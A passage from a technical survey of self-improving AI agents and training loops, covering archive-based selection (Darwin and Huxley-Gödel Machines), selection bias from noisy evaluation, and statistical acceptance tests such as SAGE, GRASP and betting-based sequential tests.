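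Some of the improvement came from better tools, such as an editor that can show selected lines and replace a single string. Other edits made the agent attempt a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. These changes also helped when the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used in the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent.

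Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two versions that choose differently what to modify:

| What the loop modifies next | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A weighted draw from the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest version that can still edit code | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the agent made almost no progress on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. A bad edit harms both the agent's performance and its next edit, because the damaged agent has to write that edit. Always returning to the highest scorer recovers 17 points of the 27-point gap between the bottom and top rows on SWE-bench, and 16 of the 24 on Polyglot. By this measure, most of the archive's benefit comes from being able to go back at all, and about a third comes from sometimes going back to a weaker candidate.

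That third is the less certain part. Even if both SWE-bench scores came from 200 tasks, the most that any agent was tested on, their difference would have a standard error of about 5 points from the choice of tasks alone. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so its result is repeatable, but Zhang and colleagues report no standard deviation for the version that always picks the highest scorer. The full SWE-bench run also cost more, at about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the same number of rounds without an archive.

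Wang and colleagues ran a second comparison, between the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, an earlier coding agent that always modifies its best version. Each got 800 task evaluations. Weighted selection won by much less this time, scoring 53.3 percent to SICA's 50.0 on 60 SWE-bench tasks (a gap of two tasks) and 27.1 percent to 25.4 on Polyglot (about one task). SICA also ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after using 45 percent of its budget, and might have closed the gap without them. Both comparisons favor weighted selection over always restarting from the best version, but the advantage could be anywhere from one or two percentage points to ten.

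### Scoring a candidate by its descendants

The weights so far start from a candidate's own score, but a good starting point is one that leads to good successors. Wang and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine around this difference. They borrow the biological term *clade* for an agent together with all its descendants, and estimate the agent's promise as the share of all tests that its clade has passed:

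promise(a) = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade).

Suppose two agents and their children each take 60 tests. Agent A passes 30, and its two children pass 20 and 22. Agent B passes 24, and its two children pass 33 and 36. A scores higher than B, 50 percent to 40, but A's clade (A and its children) passes 72 of 180 tests, or 40 percent, while B's passes 93, or 52 percent. B is therefore the better agent to continue from. Pooling the results also triples the number of tests behind each estimate, which reduces noise.

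The system chooses by Thompson sampling, a method that picks options according to how likely they are to be the best. For each agent it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(m(1 + passes), m(1 + failures)),

and modifies the agent with the highest draw. This distribution is centered near the clade's pass rate and is wide when there are few tests, so an agent with little evidence sometimes wins. With m = 1, B's draw would beat A's about 99 percent of the time. The multiplier m is the total budget divided by what remains of it. It starts at 1 and reaches 10 when a tenth of the budget is left, which narrows the distributions and shifts the search from exploring toward its best lines.

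Wang and colleagues also separate testing from modifying. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each working agent on a fixed batch of tasks, even if it fails the first nine in a row. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tests one agent on one task at a time. It again chooses the agent by Thompson sampling, but this time uses each agent's own results. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents. At 60 tests per agent, the same budget would cover 13.

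In the finished search trees, the clade estimate correlated with the best later result at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, compared with at most 0.44 for the two earlier systems. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best result from the estimate. Most of the advantage on SWE-bench comes from giving more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without that weighting, the correlation is 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44.

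The new system's final agent solved 56.7 percent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, two more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, and scored 30.5 percent on Polyglot, compared with 27.1 percent. These accuracy gains are too small to establish much. The reduction in computation is larger, from 1,231 allocated processor hours to 517 on SWE-bench and from 2,385 to 347 on Polyglot. Part of that reduction comes from running tests and modifications in parallel without waiting, so the clade estimate doesn't account for all of it.

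A longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the agent's score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. The final agent also solved 40.1 percent of tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, compared with 34.8 percent for the original agent, so at least some of the improvement carried over.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a perfect measure of a clade's promise would be enough to reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine. The proof assumes that searching for proofs uses none of the budget and that tests are repeatable. The theorem concerns the expected result of the best agent a clade will eventually contain, whereas the working system has only the average of the tests run so far. The theorem therefore supports selecting by a clade's promise but does not show how accurately the system estimates it.

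### Greedy, random and softmax continuation

In *SLIC*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) isolate the selection rule more cleanly than the coding-agent studies do. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to adjust analog circuits over several turns. At each turn in training, the model proposes eight edits to the same circuit, and a simulator scores the results. All eight contribute to the weight update, but only one becomes the circuit for the next turn. The greedy rule picks the highest-scoring circuit, the random rule picks any valid circuit at random, and the softmax rule samples a circuit based on its score, using the formula above.

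They then tested the trained models on their own, allowing one edit per turn for up to eight turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the circuit met all its targets, along with results from an earlier experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Experiment | Circuits tested | Greedy | Random | Softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main, 4B model | Types seen in training | 66.5% | 87.1% | 84.3% |
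| Main, 4B model | New types | 43.9% | 70.6% | 72.6% |
| Earlier, 7B model | Types seen in training | 63.4% | 65.0% | 64.6% |
| Earlier, 7B model | New types | 58.7% | 52.6% | 66.1% |

In the main experiment, greedy continuation is clearly worst. It is 20.7 points worse than random continuation on familiar circuits (95 percent interval 18.1 to 23.3) and 26.7 points worse on new ones. Softmax and random continuation are close. Random is 2.8 points better on familiar circuits and softmax is 2.1 points better on new ones, but the latter difference could be chance.

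In the earlier experiment, most of greedy's deficit disappears, and greedy beats random continuation on new circuits. That experiment differed from the main one in its model, circuit targets and number of training turns, so the cause of the change is unclear. The intervals in the main experiment cover only the choice of test tasks, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if Xu and colleagues repeated the training.

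Greedy continuation may do badly here because it gives the model little practice at recovering from poor edits, a problem separate from dead ends. In training, the model mostly sees circuits that follow the best of eight edits, but in testing it must continue from the result of its single edit, which is often worse. This explanation fits Xu and colleagues' analysis, in which the softmax-trained model recovered more consistently after a setback, while the greedy-trained model wrote longer answers that repeatedly returned to whether to undo earlier edits.

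The rules also choose only among eight siblings from the same turn, so they can't return to a circuit from three turns ago. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how much to favor high scores, but little about the value of an archive.

### Training the model while choosing where to start

Yuksekgonul and colleagues come closest to testing training and archive selection together. Their method trains a model on a single problem while the model tries to solve it. In each of 50 steps, PUCT picks eight earlier solutions, the model writes 64 new attempts from each, and the method uses the results to update the model's weights and the archive. They switched off each part in turn on a contest to write the fastest program for a calculation on a graphics processor. The table shows the running time of the best program in microseconds.

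| | Every attempt starts from scratch | PUCT picks an earlier solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen model | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Model trained during the search | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training alone reduced the time by less than 2 percent. Reusing earlier solutions reduced it by 61 percent, and adding training cut the remaining time by 42 percent. Training therefore helped far more when the model reused earlier solutions, probably because a model that always starts from scratch never practices on good solutions.

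The selection rule mattered less than reusing earlier solutions at all. Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced PUCT with a rule that picks the best solution 90 percent of the time and explores at random the other 10 percent. The best program then took 1,329 microseconds, which is 10 percent slower than with PUCT but faster than the best human entry, at 1,371. They note that this nearly greedy rule does well when a run finds a good solution early by luck, and that a lack of exploration hurt more in their early experiments on other problems. Each figure is the best program from a run, so a 10 percent difference could partly be luck.

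This loop draws a program to improve from its archive, but it always continues training from the model's latest weights. If training damaged the model, drawing an earlier program would not restore an earlier copy of the model. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) has the same structure. For each update, PUCT picks eight earlier solutions, a small model trained during the search proposes how to improve them, and a larger frozen model carries out the proposals.

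*Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) adds the missing rollback but does not use a weighted choice among checkpoints. After each round of training, its loop compares the new model with the one the round started from, and either keeps the new model or restores the complete earlier state. Its archive holds solved problems, which later rounds use as references. Solutions from a rejected round can still enter the archive, even though the model that produced them is discarded.

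Researchers thus appear to have tested the parts separately: training in segments with rollback to the single best checkpoint, sampling by weight from an archive of programs or agents while the model stays frozen, and sampling by weight from an archive of solutions with a model that is never rolled back. An experiment on the full procedure would sample model checkpoints by weight, train a segment from each, and compare the result with always restoring the best checkpoint under the same budget. Wang and colleagues list extending the approach from code to model weights as future work.

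## How noisy scores make a loop keep lucky candidates

Rollback and weighted selection both compare scores to decide what to keep. When a loop picks the highest of many noisy scores, the winner is often a candidate that got lucky, so its score tends to overstate its true quality. This effect is called selection bias. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased.

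### The best of sixteen equal candidates

Suppose a loop produces 16 candidates that would each solve exactly half of all possible tasks, and scores each one on its own random sample of 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. Any single score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top candidate will typically score about 59 percent. On 100 new tasks it would average 50 percent, like the others.

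The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 100 of them, the top scorer would appear 12.5 points better than it is. Testing each of the 16 candidates on 400 tasks instead of 100 would halve the bias to about 4.4 points.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Hu and Tang give a formula for the split. Let s be the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates, e the standard error of each score, and κ the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws (1.77 for 16). If the errors are independent, the winner's lead over the average candidate divides into

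real lead = κs² / √(s² + e²)

luck = κe² / √(s² + e²).

With 16 candidates and a standard error of 5 points, this gives:

| Spread of true quality (s) | Winner's apparent lead | Real part | Luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 8.8 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 2 points | 9.5 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| 5 points | 12.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 10 points | 19.7 | 15.8 | 3.9 |

Smith and Winkler reported the same pattern in a 2007 correction to their paper, with less disappointment when the options differ more. Selection bias is therefore worst late in a loop, when the candidates are all small variations on a good version. Testing every candidate on the same tasks helps somewhat, because an unusually easy set raises all the scores together and doesn't change which candidate wins.

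### A lucky score that stays on the books

Suppose the loop keeps the winner's score of 59 and produces 16 more candidates in each round, all with a true quality of 50 percent. After two rounds the best score averages about 60, and after ten rounds about 63. The best score rises quickly and then levels off, as a real learning curve would, although the candidates' true quality is still 50 percent.

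The stored score also blocks real improvements, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. A candidate with a true quality of 55 percent has only an 18 percent chance of beating a stored score of 59 percent, and a 4 percent chance of beating 63 percent.

Re-scoring the incumbent on fresh tasks every round removes the inflated threshold, but also the protection it gave against bad candidates. The table shows the chance that an incumbent with a true quality of 50 percent is replaced in one round.

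| Challenger | Incumbent keeps its score of 59 | Loop re-scores the incumbent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One candidate with a true quality of 55 | 18% | 74% |
| The best of 16 candidates with a true quality of 45 | 3% | 72% |

In the second row, re-scoring corrects for the incumbent's luck, but the challenger's score still benefits from being the best of 16. It would be fairer to re-score the challenger too before the loop accepts it. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) uses the term "overtuning" for the result of accepting a worse version because of a lucky score, and measures it as the gap in true test error between the current incumbent and the best earlier incumbent.

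Mathematical analysis supports not re-scoring the incumbent. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, Antipov and Doerr (2024) analysed a simple algorithm that keeps one string of n bits, makes one variant at a time and switches to the variant unless it scores lower. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, and noise sometimes flips a bit before scoring. If the algorithm re-scores its current string at every step, it stays fast only when the noise rate shrinks roughly as 1/n². Without re-scoring, it stays fast even at a constant noise rate. With a 10 percent chance of a flipped bit, their upper bound on the expected number of steps is only about 36 percent higher than with no noise.

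If the algorithm retests a good string at every step, the string will eventually score badly and be replaced. An inflated score does less harm, because the algorithm can usually find a string whose true score is that high. A language model revising a prompt may be unable to find one that good, so the result may not apply there.

There is little direct evidence from AI loops. In one setting, with three runs, Hu and Tang drew new tasks in every round, and this did not raise the final gain. They did find signs of lock-in. With 16 tasks, the measured benefit of changes accepted in the first round was too high by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that their model predicted. For changes that replaced an incumbent that had already won a comparison, it was too high by 5.2 points, while the model predicted 9.7. The incumbent's own luck would explain the difference, since a challenger's luck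 has to exceed it.

Their main study had small language models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school maths problems. Each loop reused one set of tasks throughout. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate tasks by 13 to 20 points with a set of 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256, depending on the setting. On the bank messages, the scores of loops with 16 tasks rose by 12.5 points, while accuracy on the separate tasks fell by 0.6 points.

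*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested small models that revised their own prompts when no large improvement was available. Keeping every change that scored higher on the same 40 tasks led to 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 percent of them failed to raise accuracy on a separate set of 120 tasks. The most fragile agent lost 4.9 points. The number of changes suggests that the loop re-scored its current prompt. If it had kept the winning score, and all the candidates had been equally good, even 1,000 rounds would have produced fewer than seven changes on average. The loss of accuracy is less certain than the high number of changes, because Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their early runs but not in their larger, pre-registered study.

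### Looking for improvements among 100 skills

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, argue that this kind of noise is the main reason agents with frozen models stop improving. They define the resolution of an evaluation as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. They hypothesize that models do propose better prompts, skills and scaffolds, but that the loop's evaluation is too noisy to identify them.

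In a test of whether good proposals exist, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 100 skills after studying 78 attempts at ten Terminal-Bench tasks. An agent then used each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks, making 16,000 attempts in total. The average success rate was 49.2 percent. Picking the best skill separately for each task raised the estimate to 61.8 percent.

That estimate is itself a maximum over noisy results, so Zeng and colleagues simulated 100 equally good skills and applied the same calculation. The simulation gave 58.4 percent, which leaves 3.4 points as evidence of real differences. This gap depends on how similar the statistical model allows the skills to be. Other settings gave gaps of 2.2 to 6.4 points, and at the low end the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

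They also cite one skill with a 57.5 percent success rate across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average. This is weaker evidence, because a success rate based on 160 attempts has a standard error of up to 4 points, and the luckiest of 100 equal skills could easily score that far above the average.

A second set of 100 skills tested whether common selection methods can find the good ones. On 11 Terminal-Bench tasks, only about 30 percent of these skills did worse than the starting version, give or take 14 points, so most of them probably helped. Each selection method saw only one or two attempts per skill on each task, and the remaining attempts served to estimate which skill was really better. These are the rates at which each method picked the better of two skills:

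| Selection method | Picked the better skill |
| --- | --- |
| Result of one attempt | 49.7% |
| The rule used by SkillOpt-Lite, a skill optimizer, with two attempts | 48.6% |
| The rule used by GEPA, with two attempts | 48.6% |
| Language models reading one attempt, three versions | 45.4% to 49.0% |

With only one attempt per skill, a result near 50 percent was almost inevitable. If one skill solves a task 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent, comparing one attempt from each and breaking ties at random picks the better skill only 55 percent of the time. Real loops usually add up results over many tasks. Over 18 tasks with the same success rates, the better skill would win about 73 percent of the time, but only about 57 percent if its advantage were 3 percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one attempt is useless for choosing between skills, but weaker evidence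 that selection in working loops is no better than chance.

### Recorded gains that disappear on a second look

The strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from complete runs. Zeng and colleagues re-tested every version that SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA had accepted in eight runs of each method on each of two models. The search had scored each version on one attempt at each of 18 validation tasks. The re-test used eight attempts at each of the same tasks.

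The loops' recorded gains grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points, but on re-testing they were between +0.4 and −3.2 points. There were only 18 tasks, so the recorded gains amounted to one or two extra tasks solved. The re-test used the same tasks, so overfitting to them can't explain the loss. Most of the recorded gain must have come from luck in individual attempts.

*AIRA2* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that do machine-learning research. Its experiments trace the decline in these agents' results during long searches to evaluation noise, whereas earlier work had attributed it to overfitting to the validation data. With a more consistent evaluation, the system's average percentile rank on a set of machine-learning competitions rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72.

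If noise holds a loop back, reducing it should help even when the proposals come from the same model. Zeng and colleagues tested this with SkillOpt-Lite over 16 runs of up to eight rounds, averaging 16 validation attempts per candidate instead of using one. The mean final test score rose from 61.4 to 64.4 percent, and the best run's score rose from 64.8 to 72.7 percent. With single attempts, an ordinary candidate would sometimes score around 80 percent by luck, and the search would lock in on it and stall within four rounds because nothing could beat that score. Averaging required 16 times as many validation attempts per candidate. The three-point rise in the mean is the safer figure, because the best run is a maximum over 16.

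Other results suggest that a shortage of good proposals also limits these loops. Hu and Tang found that the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites improved on the version they replaced. All the skills in the two sets of 100 were first proposals, made while easy improvements were still available. Hu and Tang also found that a larger selection set raised real gains on question sorting but not on school maths, where no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

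### Evaluation noise and run-to-run variance

A published score for a self-improvement method has two sources of randomness. Testing the same final prompt twice can give different scores, and running the whole loop twice can give different prompts. Zeng and colleagues write the variance of a single score as

Var(score) = σ² + τ²,

where σ² is the evaluation noise, averaged over the versions that the method might produce, and τ² is the variance in true quality between independent runs.

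Each method was run at least eight times, and each final version was tested 8 or 16 times. The variance among repeated tests of one version gives σ². The variance among the runs' average scores gives τ², after subtracting σ² divided by the number of tests to remove the noise left in those averages. For GEPA on Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.6 Luna, σ was 3.6 points and τ was 6.0, so a single run tested once had a standard deviation of about 7 points. For SkillOpt-Lite with the same model, σ was 3.9 and τ was only 1.0.

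Accepting lucky candidates can increase τ. All runs start from the same version, so τ begins at zero, but chance then affects each run differently. By the last round of the re-tested runs, τ² was between 4.2 and 24.5 squared points, which is a standard deviation of about 2 to 5 points.

These two variances determine how many runs a fair comparison needs. To detect a true difference of Δ between two methods 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent false-positive rate, each method needs about

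N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ² + τ²) / Δ²

independent runs, each tested once. Zeng and colleagues surveyed 171 results from nine papers and found that the proposed method typically led its strongest competitor by 3.4 points. The median standard deviation of a single run on Terminal-Bench was about 4.1 points, so the formula gives

N = 15.7 × 16.8 / 11.6 ≈ 23

runs per method. The same margin needs about 5 runs on a spreadsheet benchmark, 10 on one about office documents and 19 on one about simulated household tasks. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. One Terminal-Bench run uses about 43 million tokens, so comparing two methods this way would take around 2 billion, before counting the final tests. None of the 171 results came with a variance estimate, and only six averaged more than one run.

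Testing each final version repeatedly provides part of the precision without new runs, because it reduces the test noise, σ². With many tests of each final version, the Terminal-Bench comparison would need about 3 runs per method instead of 23. Repeated testing can't reduce the variance between runs, τ², so if a method varies widely from run to run, a single run won't be representative however many times it is tested.

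When a loop chooses between two fixed candidates, the only variance is σ², so the choice is easier than comparing methods, but it still takes many evaluation runs. If σ is 4 points on the 53 Terminal-Bench test tasks, then by the same formula, detecting a 3.4-point difference takes about 22 passes through all the tasks with each candidate.

### Small accidents that spread through an agent's memory

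Runs can drift apart even without a selection step. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and read them before later ones. They tested two such methods on 12 groups of tasks, with three runs each. In 17 of the 24 cases, results varied more between runs than they did for an agent without memory. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, and both methods were compared with the same no-memory runs, so the overall finding that variation increased is more reliable than the exact count.

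In one group of tasks, a map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated the distance with a formula for points on a sphere. The estimate occasionally passed, so the agent saved the method as a lesson and used it more and more in later tasks. Runs that happened to save it early used it most. The lesson entered memory by luck, and nothing later removed it.

The order of the tasks mattered too. On the WebArena benchmark, one of the methods gained 1.5 points over the agent without memory when tasks came in the usual order, which starts with easier ones. In random order it lost 4.5 points. The gain was small enough to be chance, but the loss is less likely to be. Ye and colleagues found many notes that recommended actions the agent couldn't take, such as calling a programming interface from a browser. Giving the note-writing model the grading criteria, error messages and clearer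 instructions recovered 31 percent of the loss, so most of it remains unexplained.

### Where the hypothesis may not hold

Zeng and colleagues studied only agents with frozen weights, and they caution that training may behave differently. They used only Terminal-Bench to test both sets of 100 skills and to re-test the complete runs, and the re-tests cover two methods and two models. Stronger future models might produce less noise, although the three models they compared had similar noise levels on Terminal-Bench.

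Loops that change weights face a similar measurement problem. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained model twice on 200 maths problems, with settings that should have made it choose the same answers both times. It appeared to learn 6 problems and forget 9. Most of these changes occurred because servers process several requests together, which slightly alters the calculations. In a separate check, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4. Estimating each problem's success rate from 128 attempts reduced the false changes to one problem forgotten and none learned. Under this stricter measurement, training on a stronger model's answers still improved results on problems that the original model rarely solved.

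Zeng and colleagues consider program evolution the most likely exception. There, the loop revises a program and scores it by running it, often with the same result every time. Such searches have made steady gains on tasks like speeding up graphics-processor code. Repeatable scoring removes the luck of individual attempts, but a candidate can still benefit from which tasks happen to be in the test. Hu and Tang's models always chose their most likely answer, which made their scores nearly repeatable, yet their scores on 16 tasks were still inflated by 13 to 20 points. A repeatable score is safest when it measures the goal itself, such as whether a program finds a shorter route through one particular map.

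When a loop must rely on a sample of tasks, Hu and Tang suggest keeping a small audit set that never influences selection. They scored the starting instruction and a late incumbent on 64 audit tasks, which added a tenth to the evaluation budget of a loop that selected on 16 tasks. The audit removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real gains, and measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred tasks.

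## Statistical tests for accepting a change

A candidate can outscore the incumbent by luck, so a developer can require it to pass an acceptance test before it replaces the incumbent. These tests range from a fixed winning margin to rules that limit errors over an entire run. Stricter tests accept fewer bad changes but also reject more good ones.

### A fixed margin

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself. Each new checkpoint played 400 games against the best player so far and replaced it in generating training games only if it won more than 55 percent of them. A checkpoint that was only equally strong would pass this test by luck about 2 percent of the time.

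The margin also excluded real improvements. A checkpoint that would win 52 percent of its games in the long run had an 11 percent chance of passing, and one that would win 55 percent had about an even chance.

DeepMind removed the check in the successor, AlphaZero, which updated a single network continually and always generated games with the latest weights. AlphaZero still won 61 percent of its games against AlphaGo Zero. The two programs differed in other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the check, but a loop can evidently work without one in some settings. Go is a favorable setting because the rules determine exactly who won each game, and a new weakness tends to produce losses that the network can learn from. A bad line in a prompt may not be corrected this way.

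Some developers set the margin at zero and rely on later checks. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents that is unrelated to Lin's method of the same name, scores each candidate by averaging its accuracy in simulated conversations with 100 minus its percentage of bad cases. A candidate moves forward if its score is at least as high as the deployed version's. An equally good candidate would pass about half the time, so most of the protection has to come from a later comparison with the deployed version on live traffic, human approval, and a saved copy of the previous version.

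### Counting wins and regressions

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares the incumbent and the candidate task by task, because newly solved tasks can offset broken ones in an average score. A task is a win if only the candidate solves it and a regression if only the incumbent does. The test ignores tasks that both solve or both fail, because they don't show which version is better.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each remaining task. Five wins and three regressions are weak evidence of improvement, because a fair coin lands heads at least five times in eight tosses with probability 93/256, or about 0.36. Eight wins and no regressions are much stronger evidence, because the probability of eight heads is 1/256, or about 0.004. A keep-best rule would accept the candidate in either case.

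SAGE also has a penalty weight λ, at least 1, that makes breaking a solved task count for more than solving a new one. With w wins and ℓ regressions, it accepts a candidate only if

w − λℓ > 0,

P[Bin(w + ℓ, λ/(1 + λ)) ≥ w] < α, and

ℓ/n ≤ τ.

Here Bin(m, q) is the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q, α is the significance level, n is the number of validation tasks the incumbent solves, and τ caps the share of them that an edit may break. With λ = 2, two wins for every regression would only break even, so the candidate has to do better than a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time. These are the resulting probabilities:

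| Wins and regressions | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 3 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 28 and 20 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.035 | 0.20 |
| 8 and 0 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

The second and fourth records both show a gain of eight tasks, but only the fourth is convincing. The cap can reject a candidate even when the evidence for an overall gain is strong. If the incumbent solves 40 tasks and τ is 5 percent, the cap allows two regressions, so an edit with 30 wins and 5 regressions fails.

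Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with the keep-best rule used by the skill optimizer SkillOpt, on five benchmarks with four models. Both rules received the same number of proposed edits from the same optimizer. The regression rate, which is the share of solved tasks that accepted edits broke, was lower with SAGE in 19 of the 20 combinations and equal in the other. SAGE's final score was higher in all 20, by 8.7 points on average. The task-by-task comparison alone, without the significance test, accounted for 6.2 of those points. With DeepSeek-V4 on a set of research-level maths questions, the final score rose from 34.15 to 48.78, and the regression rate fell from 36.5 percent to zero.

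SAGE rejects edits for breaking solved tasks, so part of the fall in regressions follows from its design. The final scores are better evidence. Wang and colleagues report no variation between runs, but higher scores in all 20 settings are hard to attribute to luck. However, they tuned λ, α and τ on held-out data, and the keep-best rule has no such settings to tune.

The test also needs pass-or-fail results. It counts wins without measuring their size, so it can miss a small but consistent improvement on tasks with graded scores.

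### Paired and pooled tests

The same scores can pass a paired test and fail a pooled one, which treats the two versions' results as unrelated samples. Suppose the incumbent solves 50 of 100 tasks and the candidate solves those 50 and 8 more. In a pooled test, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, and the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions were equally good) is about 0.13. A paired test gives 0.004 because it compares the versions on each task, which removes the variation in task difficulty.

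Kong (2026) ran into this problem in *Local-First RSI*, where an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote a prompt for a 4-billion-parameter model. The loop ran entirely on one Mac. Pooled tests were so conservative on a mixed set of tasks that the loop stalled, so Kong replaced them with a sign-flip test, which also handles graded scores. The test subtracts the incumbent's score from the candidate's on each task, randomly flips the signs of these differences many times, and counts how often the total is at least as high as the real total. For eight equal wins and no regressions, this happens on average once in 256 rounds of flipping, which matches the coin-toss calculation.

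With the paired test, every run that accepted at least two candidates raised the prompt's score from 0.65 to between 1.6 and the maximum of 2.0. This range excludes any run that accepted fewer, so it describes the successful runs rather than the average run.

A paired comparison can match chance events as well as tasks. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent that edits its own weights overnight runs the edited copy and the previous night's version on the same tasks with the same random seeds. Because full tasks take a long time, the agent also compares measures taken at every step, such as the share of steps on which it does nothing. These provide many more observations, but an improvement in them does not necessarily mean that the agent completes more tasks.

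### A hard limit on regressions

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict limit on regressions and no significance test. Its agents operate electronic health records using a small library of written skills. For each batch of tasks, a model proposes up to four edits, each adding, changing or removing a skill. The loop tries every edit on 36 earlier tasks, ideally half failed and half passed.

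An agent's results vary between attempts, so the loop first reruns the current library on the same 36 tasks. Let F₀ be the number of old failures that it now passes and R₀ the number of old passes that it now fails, and let F and R be the same counts for the edited library. The loop accepts an edit only if

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀.

Suppose the current library passes 3 tasks that previously failed and fails 2 that previously passed. An edited library that passes 7 of the previous failures and fails 3 of the previous passes has a net gain of 3 tasks over the current library, but the loop rejects it because 3 regressions exceed the budget of 2. An edited library that passes 5 and fails 2 has a smaller net gain but is acceptable.

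On MedAgentBench, a benchmark of health-record tasks, the full method raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 40.6 to 88.8 percent. Accuracy reached 81.8 percent without the regression budget and 63.5 percent without any acceptance test. The 7-point effect of the budget is about two and a half times its standard error, based on five runs of the full method and three without the budget.

Moll and colleagues then added the same test to five other self-improvement methods. All five improved on familiar kinds of tasks, by 1.6 to 15.0 points, but none improved on new kinds by more than the variation between runs. GRASP did improve on new kinds, which Moll and colleagues attribute to its small library, where the model can correct or remove old skills, whereas several of the other methods mostly add text. An acceptance test applies only to proposed changes, so a bad line of text stays if the loop never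 proposes removing it.

### Why one validation set wears out

These tests control errors only when a single candidate is tested on tasks that had no influence on it. A loop typically breaks both conditions. If it tests, at a significance level of 5 percent, 100 candidates that are no better than the incumbent, about five will pass. The chance that at least one passes is over 99 percent if the tests are independent.

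Developers can raise the threshold to correct for the number of tests, but this does not address the second problem, which is that each accepted candidate carries some information about the validation tasks and the next candidate builds on it. In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack on machine-learning competitions that exploits such information. For example, an attacker could submit 200 lists of random answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, keep the roughly 100 that score above 50 percent, and answer each question by majority vote among them. The vote would score about 60 percent on those questions and 50 percent on new ones. An ordinary test that treated the vote as a single new candidate would put its score more than six standard errors above chance.

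Blum and Hardt proposed limiting how much each evaluation reveals. Their Ladder method reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The same year, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a related method in *The Reusable Holdout*. It reports the training result if the training and validation results roughly agree, and otherwise reports the validation result with random noise added.

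Checking the result after every few tasks and stopping as soon as it becomes significant raises the false-positive rate. For a two-sided 5 percent test checked at ten evenly spaced points, the rate rises to about 19 percent. Sequential tests allow early stopping without this increase.

### A test that works by betting

The sequential test in PACE treats each comparison as a bet. ZayxShawn runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and ignores ties. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of it on the candidate each time the two versions disagree, so

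wealth becomes 1.5 × wealth after a win, and 0.5 × wealth after a regression.

The loop accepts the candidate as soon as wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, the candidate is rejected.

The threshold is 20 because the chosen error rate is 5 percent, and 1/0.05 = 20. When wins and regressions are equally likely, the bet is fair and the average wealth stays at 1. If wealth reached 20 more than 5 percent of the time, a bettor who stopped there would hold more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5 percent limit therefore holds however often the loop checks the result.

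Allowing the test to stop early means it needs more straight wins to accept a change. Seven bring wealth to only 17.1, so the test needs eight, while a paired test with the number of decisive tasks fixed in advance needs five. A single regression raises the requirement from eight wins to ten.

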